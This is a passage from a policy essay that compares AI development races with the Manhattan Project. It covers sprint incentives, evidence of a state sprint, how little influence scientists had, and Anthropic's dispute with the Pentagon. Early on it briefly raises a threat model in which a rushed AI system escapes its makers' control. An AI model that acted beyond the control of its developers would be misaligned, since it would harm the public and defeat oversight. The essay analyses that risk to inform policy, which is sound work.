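Belfield worries that people will call for a sprint once they think a rival has a 10% chance of getting there first. If $q$ is 10%, $L$ has to be more than ten times $H$ to justify a sprint. That was easy to believe in 1940, when $L$ was the harm from Hitler having the only atomic bomb. With AI, $H$ could be much larger, because a rushed system that its makers cannot control might do the same damage whoever built it. Sprinting could also raise $q$, since a rival that noticed would have a reason to start.

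Better evidence about $q$ would therefore be very valuable. Belfield suggests tracking whether leading researchers stop publishing, where the advanced chips are, and how much governments spend. Peierls and Flyorov looked for physicists who had stopped publishing, but this method could not rule out a small secret group. AI may be easier to monitor in one respect, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, though outsiders may not be able to tell what the data centre is running.

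The most useful evidence would distinguish a state sprint from ordinary business. Hatz finds that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because the technology has so many civilian uses. Chinese companies would release better models with or without a sprint. It would be much stronger evidence of a sprint if the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips or moved their best researchers to a closed site.

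*America's Superintelligence Project* claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, China could stay close by stealing from them, without a sprint of its own, and an American sprint would speed up both countries.

It would also help to know whether a rival would agree to stop. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about slowing down. These statements commit them to little until someone accepts. But if China accepted such an offer and let others check its compliance, we would learn more about its intentions than we would from another estimate of its budget.

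### Whether those who raise the alarm control the response

Belfield also advises experts not to give up their power too easily, but a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis suggests they may have little power. In a passage quoted by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, Burja and Lerangis conclude that only those who hold the power to decide can count on shaping the outcome, because expertise, prestige and access to leaders were not enough for Szilard and Bohr.

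Bohr had access to both Churchill and Roosevelt. In 1944 he urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but the two leaders soon agreed to keep the bomb secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

Szilard also failed to persuade American leaders. In 1945 he told James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, that the United States should not use the bomb on Japan and that scientists should advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression", according to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). That June, President Truman's advisers rejected a proposal by Szilard and six colleagues to demonstrate the bomb without attacking a city, according to the Nuclear Museum. Szilard then collected 68 signatures on a petition that probably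 never reached Truman.

Langosco accepts the weaker conclusion that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. Other critics reply that Szilard and Bohr had taken on an unusually hard task, and that officials saw them as experts on building a bomb, not on whether to use it. They also point to successes such as the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering. Even Szilard partly succeeded after the war, when he campaigned for civilian control of the American nuclear programme and Congress largely agreed.

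The critics are right that Burja and Lerangis go too far, since Frisch and Peierls changed British policy while they were enemy aliens. But scientists had much more influence over whether to build the bomb than over what happened to it afterwards. Frisch and Peierls were asking for a weapon that a government at war was inclined to want, whereas Bohr and Szilard were asking for restraint.

Some of the people warning about AI run companies that make it. Palladium raises the question of whether Szilard would have kept control of the bomb if he had built it in his own organisation. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly tests this. The company could refuse two uses of its model, whereas no physicist at Los Alamos could refuse a use of the bomb. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors", so its refusal could not keep other companies' AI out of autonomous weapons.

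The companies have not been able to dictate regulation either. Cappelletti reports that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, which puts him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

### Urgency without a deadline

The war gave officials a reason to hurry but also a reason to refuse, since a bomb finished too late could not help win it. German and Japanese officials rejected a bomb for that reason. Officials can't reject an AI project on the same grounds, because AI has no equivalent deadline. Aschenbrenner uses a rival's progress as the deadline instead, because he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. But nobody knows when a rival will succeed, and no armistice will make further work on AI pointless.

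Officials also have no date by which they must act. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe that rules in force could have prevented. Waiting one more year to study the problem may look reasonable every time. Over five years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

Official delay held up work on the bomb in 1940 and 1941, so people who wanted one built had to push officials to act. With AI, companies can continue development while governments delay, and competitors and investors give them reasons to hurry. The lack of a deadline therefore mainly hurts those who want regulation or a pause.

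In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, partly because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The war made it more urgent to settle who would supply the armed forces, but it gave officials no deadline for deciding whether companies should build more powerful models.

Legislators can set dates for action that do not depend on whether officials feel any urgency. The European Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, the date set by law, and by October the Commission was questioning both companies.
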